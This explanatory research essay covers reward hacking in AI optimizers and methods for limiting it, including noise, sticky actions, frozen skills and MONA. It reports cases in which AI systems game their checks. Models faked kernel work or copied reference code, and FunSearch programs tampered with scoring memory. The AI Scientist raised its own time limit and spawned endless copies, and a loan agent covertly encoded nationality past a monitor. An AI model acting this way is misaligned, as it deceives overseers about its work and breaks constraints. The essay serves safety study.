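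*Kevin* (2025), which also trained models to write kernels, explains why exploits spread when the task is too difficult. In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference program instead of writing its own. When it couldn't write a correct kernel, the copies were probably the only attempts that earned any reward, and the training method magnified their effect.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task, and training scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. If half of the attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful attempt gets a score of 1. If the only successful attempt is a copy of the reference program, it gets a score of about 3.9. A single exploit on a hard task can therefore influence the model almost four times as much as a single success on a task it can do half the time.

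*Kevin* reports that switching to a larger and more capable model reduced the problem but did not end it. On tasks that required combining several operations, the new model rewrote only the simple ones and left the computationally demanding ones to the existing software.

Most of these tricks needed little inspection. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of exploit, several of which only make it look as if the model did the work. For example, the model called the standard routine it was supposed to replace, wrote a new kernel but never used it, or ran one and ignored the result. Such exploits are no harder to plan than the honest solution and much easier to carry out.

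Even careful tests can miss exploits. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and a fairer speed baseline, then used two language models to search the submitted kernels for remaining exploits. The models could label a kernel "uncertain", because reading the code does not always show whether it is correct for every input.

### Searches that a language model writes

Other systems use a language model to propose ideas and an ordinary search to work out the details. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve maintains a collection of programs, uses a language model to write variations of the better ones, runs them, and keeps those with the highest scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, matching the best known solutions to most of them and improving on several.

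For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve's language model wrote programs that searched for solutions within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, instead of writing the solutions directly. Each program could examine millions of candidates and received the score of the best one it found.

Leakage occurs in AlphaEvolve, where the planner is a language model. The model chooses a search strategy without representing the individual candidates, which is close to giving the delivery robot the option "practise route B until the score stops improving". If the strategy examines a million equally likely candidates and keeps one, the search adds about 20 bits of selection, and AlphaEvolve then selects again among the strategies.

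Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of finding real solutions. Some flaws came from checks that tested a condition at a limited number of points instead of on the whole object. For example, suppose a curve has to stay above zero everywhere, but the scoring program checks only 1,000 positions along it. A curve that dips below zero between two of them will pass. If such dips allow a better score, the search will tend to keep them, even if the language model's reasoning never covered the gaps between positions.

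Terence Tao, a mathematician who worked on the project, also describes exploits of numerical tolerance. He writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the checking code, including degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate ones. The team guarded against this in some problems. When the task was to arrange points so that they formed no convex polygon of a certain size, the team gave a score of minus infinity to any arrangement with two points too close together or three points almost in a line.

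These accounts don't show which exploits came from the language model and which came from the search alone. The distinction matters less here than it would for a person, because AlphaEvolve keeps whatever scores well.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, exploited even lower-level details with weaker language models. Dharna and colleagues quote Alex Novikov, one of its developers, who says that the models had no advanced knowledge of the mathematical problem and that FunSearch's creativity came from gradually improving code. Yet some of the programs interfered with the scoring code by altering their inputs or returning unexpected types of number. One located the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to produce, which a search over lists of points could not have done. Novikov suspects that systems that write code are especially prone to this, because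 code can affect the software that runs it.

The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper, behaved more like an agent that inspects on demand. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment reached the limit, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it made a program start new copies of itself without end. Extending the time limit was a coarse idea that required only a small detail to carry out, and the system had a reason to look for that detail once its original plan had failed. It broke a constraint to improve its chances of completing the work, rather than raising a score without doing the work.

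Language models can also influence the exploits that another agent learns. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgments of progress to give an additional reward to an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon game. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It reached an unprecedented 40 percent success rate, but did so on the first level by killing and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then looked different at every step, and the environment counted the task as complete when a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle.

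Earlier algorithms had not discovered this exploit. The researchers speculated that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. A coarse planner could represent the exploit as "eat the mould and wait", but only if it had reason to expect this to work. Here, the agent discovered the exploit during training, and a later planner could reuse it without repeating the search.

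Information can replace search in the same way. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem about sets of points for which mathematicians already knew a good construction. Without hints, it found only much weaker ones. When they told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one, it made progress immediately and eventually matched the known result. Their experiment concerned legitimate mathematics, but a similar hint could help an agent find an exploit. Programmers had discussed the delayed-calculation trick on GitHub, for example, so a model that has read the discussion doesn't need to find the trick by chance.

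## Ways to keep optimization away from fine detail, and what they cost

Premises 3, 4 and 5 of the optimistic argument often fail when left to chance, but designers can try to make them true. They can make fine details too unreliable to exploit, fix the low-level behaviour in advance, or change what training rewards.

### Making details unreliable

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design robot controllers. They tested most candidates in simulation because tests on real robots could take days, but the controllers often came to depend on details that existed only in the simulator.

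In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey describe evolving controllers for the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in a simulator with no noise, about as much as they had measured on the real robot, or twice as much. Without noise, one controller scored well by circling the room with turns of exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns varied in angle, so it drifted off this path and hit things.

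Too much noise in the simulator caused a different failure, in which a controller learned to rely on the noise. The controller was supposed to drive a robot towards a lamp, but when the robot faced the lamp directly, its two light sensors gave readings slightly too low to move it forwards. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and made little progress.

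Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that details should vary between trials, because controllers can exploit noise that is always present. In his *minimal simulations*, the designer lists the few features that a controller may rely on and models them roughly. Everything else changes at random from trial to trial. A controller's score is its average over several trials, so a trick that works only under some settings scores lower than behaviour that works under all of them. The permitted features also vary slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

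In one experiment, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor past a light on its left or right, then turn towards that side at the end. The simulation represented the junction by moving the robot from one corridor into the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The resulting controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation.

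Another controller steered a larger robot to a white triangle instead of a white square, under flashing lights, in 195 of 200 real-world trials. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real robot, were about 80 percent reliable in steady light and failed completely when the lights flashed.

This method supports premises 3, 4 and 5 together. If relying on a detail brings no dependable reward, training is unlikely to adjust a controller to it or build a macro-action around it, and an agent gains little from inspecting it. The drawback is that learning becomes harder. Jakobi first tried the type of controller used in the earlier triangle experiments, but repeated runs produced nothing reliable, and he had to switch to another type. He warns that reliable controllers will not evolve at all if there is too much variation.

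The designer also has to know which features to vary, and Jakobi considers identifying them the hardest part of making them unreliable. Roboticists now use a related method called *domain randomization*, which trains a controller in many versions of a simulator that differ in properties such as friction, mass and lighting. If every version uses the same faulty collision code, a robot could presumably still learn to slide with its legs hooked together. The designer's own abstraction therefore limits the protection, because designers can't deliberately vary details they haven't thought of.

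### Sticky actions in Atari games

Atari games are a cleaner test of what noise removes. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on these games, the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could do well by memorizing a sequence of button presses.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. The paper then introduces *sticky actions*, which make the game repeat the previous action instead of the new one with 25 percent probability at every time step. It compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from what is on the screen.

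| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions greatly lowered the Brute's scores and hardly changed DQN's. DQN can adjust its next move when a jump comes late, whereas the Brute depends on everything happening as it did before.

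Another common precaution is to start each game with a random delay, which is enough to break memorized sequences like Go-Explore's. But unlike sticky actions, which interfere throughout the game, the delay leaves the agent in full control once it ends. Machado and colleagues point out that the agent can still exploit bugs that need perfectly timed actions, such as one in Q\*bert.

Randomly repeating the agent's previous action can almost eliminate an exploit that needs exact timing while barely affecting one that tolerates short delays. Suppose the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 on each frame, and an exploit needs 20 button presses, each different from the last and each on an exact frame. The chance that all 20 happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 percent. If each press can instead be up to three frames late and the agent holds the button until the game responds,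 a press fails only if the game repeats the old action four times in a row. Each press then succeeds with probability $1 - 0.25^4$, or 99.6 percent, and all 20 succeed about 92 percent of the time.

A planner can still choose an exploit that requires exact actions if the reward is large enough. In the invented delivery robot example, the planner prefers route B if the simulator bug occurs on more than about one trip in 46. If the bug required a series of exact actions, each with a 75 percent chance of working, the exploit would still be worth attempting with 13 actions but not with 14.

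Noise can also hurt legitimate play. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for training such agents, reports that sticky actions typically reduce performance, although they sometimes seem to improve it. The framework still turns them on by default.

### Are exploits usually sharp?

A policy is *sharp* if small deviations destroy its gain and *flat* if they make little difference. Some AI safety researchers hope that reward hacking is usually sharp, in which case training agents to prefer flat policies would discourage it. For example, if an agent needed five exact actions to seize control of its own reward, getting one wrong might earn it very little.

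Critics reply that desirable behaviour can also be sharp. For example, a pilot might get 100 points for landing on an aircraft carrier, lose 1,000 for crashing into it, and get nothing for ejecting safely over the sea. Attempting the landing has a higher expected score than ejecting only if it succeeds more than about 91 percent of the time. A preference for flat policies would lead a pilot who takes ten seconds to react to eject. But a pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct most mistakes, which makes the same landing flat.

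This example supports the critics in another way, because faster reactions would also flatten exploits. A capable agent could learn to notice when an exploit was going wrong and correct it. An agent that searches more policies is also more likely to find a flat exploit, even if such exploits are rare. Defenders accept that the idea is a heuristic, not a proof, but argue that simple, reliable plans are still more likely to be what the designer wanted.

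Some known exploits require precise actions, while others tolerate mistakes. Pushing a ramp through a wall in hide-and-seek required the right angle, and the treasure room curse required a specific sequence of actions. The boat circling in its lagoon could recover from a bad turn, and so could the army units walking out of the learning agents' control.

An exploit can also lie below a planner's abstraction without being sharp. In the hallway with the software fault, a planner that can choose only "advance to the next row" cannot represent standing against the left wall. But a low-level controller could keep stepping left until it reached the wall, even if a quarter of its steps failed. Noise would therefore do little to prevent this exploit, although coarse planning hides it from the planner.

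Random errors are even less useful against exploits in software. Changing a few characters would break a legitimate program about as easily as one that contains an exploit, and an agent can write the same exploit in many ways. Jakobi's kind of variation is more promising. For example, if the input numbers change between runs, an agent gains nothing from a program that returns a previously saved answer.

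### Fixing the low-level behaviour

Premise 3 fails when the low-level controller learns from the proxy reward. A designer can prevent this by training the controller to imitate demonstrations and then freezing it, so that later training changes only how the planner chooses among the controller's fixed skills. If the demonstrators drove route B in the ordinary way, the delivery robot would keep driving it that way, however many points the bug was worth. Frozen skills limit the influence of the proxy reward much as a quantilizer's base distribution does, and both are only as safe as the behaviour they copy.

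Freezing also makes the planner's task easier, because the planner no longer has to adapt to a controller whose abilities change. But the robot's driving can no longer improve with practice. The planner can also combine skills in ways the demonstrators never did, which may make the controllers behave unpredictably.

A related remedy is to give the planner a fixed list of abstract actions, each taken from recorded behaviour. An agent like the one Schiewer and colleagues built would then be unable to pursue imaginary rewards by choosing codes that match no real behaviour but for which its model predicts rewards.

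When a planner chooses from a short list, real data can cover every choice. If each code consists of eight numbers with ten distinguishable values each, there are 100 million codes, far too many to test. A planner with only 64 codes can try each one a thousand times in 64,000 attempts, which leaves much less room for undetected errors in its model.

A fixed list mainly prevents the planner from pursuing imaginary rewards. It supports premise 4 only if nobody chose the recordings for their scores, because a real drive along route B can also trigger the bug. It supports premise 5 only if the planner can't add to the list.

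A short list of abstract actions would make the agent's control less precise, and Schiewer and colleagues' agent already had trouble with a running robot that required exact timing. Shorter abstract actions would give finer control, but they would also reduce how far ahead the agent could plan. Schiewer and colleagues put the useful limit for this kind of learned model at about 15 to 20 predictions in a row. Twenty predictions cover 160 steps with eight-step actions, but only 40 with two-step actions.

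### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If an early step makes a later exploit possible, training therefore reinforces both. *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA, removes the credit for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action using only

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A,$$

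where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The approval expresses how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person or another model, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

This supports premise 3 for exploits that take several steps. It also weakens the incentive that premise 5 rules out. An agent that spends a step looking for a loophole gets no credit for the points it earns later, although the overseer might approve of the step for other reasons.

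Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

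The second setting involved a finer kind of exploit. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

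The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera first, the agent could push in two boxes and score twice. Each box earned 1 point and each other step lost 0.01, so even 20 extra steps to block the camera would lose only 0.2 points, far less than the second box earned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original study's released data that a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and exploited the reward in 91.5 percent of cases. With MONA, that rate was zero, and the agent did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

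MONA generally lowers the measured reward an agent earns, and the agent is unlikely to learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a mistake. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing exploits is usually enough. MONA can still improve on frozen imitation. They prove that if the approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much expected reward as the expert.

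### Why one-step exploits remain

MONA defines a multi-step exploit as one in which at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone. If a single action earns the whole reward, training that ignores future rewards still reinforces it. In the programming task, for example, the agent could have read the tests in its prompt and written a program that only listed the expected answers.

The protection therefore depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use steps small enough to evaluate accurately. That advice conflicts with coarse planning, which saves computation by making each choice cover a long stretch of behaviour. If the delivery robot's whole trip were one step, its controller could learn to trigger the bug and get full credit for it. A language model can likewise write an entire program in one step, including any exploit it already knows how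 to use.

The approval can also bring back multi-step exploits. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision that a frozen copy of a model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to slant the summary so that the frozen model used nationality, even though no one had trained the frozen model to do so.

Designs with frozen skills can also be vulnerable if the planner can send the controller long or detailed instructions. The planner can then learn which instructions make the controller produce an exploit, even though the controller never changes. A planner that only chooses among eight named routes, by contrast, can't specify how the controller turns the wheels.

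### Whether the protection survives further training

Designers rarely stop training a system while its score is still rising, so a useful protection has to keep working as training on the proxy reward continues.

| Method | What has to stay in place | What further training can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Varying details between trials | The variation | Strengthen exploits that work in every version |
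| Sticky actions | The random repeats | Strengthen exploits that tolerate late actions |
| Frozen skills | The skills and the limits on instructions | Find exploits among combinations of skills |
| Fixed abstract actions | The list | Choose any exploit already on the list |
| MONA | Short-sighted credit and independent approval | Strengthen one-step exploits |

Noise gives its most lasting protection against sharp exploits, because more practice can't make an exact sequence reliable when the environment keeps disrupting it. It gives no lasting protection against flat exploits. Frozen skills and fixed lists can block both kinds, but only as long as designers don't try to improve them. If an engineer lets the controller learn from the trip's score, or adds the best recent drives to the list, selection acts on the fine details again.

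MONA's protection depends on the training method, so a later round of ordinary reinforcement learning could still teach the agent to block the camera. Continued MONA training does not create that incentive, but it rewards actions that the overseer mistakenly approves. The overseer's judgement is then a proxy that the agent can exploit within a single step.

Heath began to study this problem by replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with simple learned classifiers that estimated whether an action belonged to intended or exploitative behaviour. The best agent never exploited the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It may have avoided the exploit only because it had learned so little. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. With longer training,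 the agent might learn the intended task or learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.
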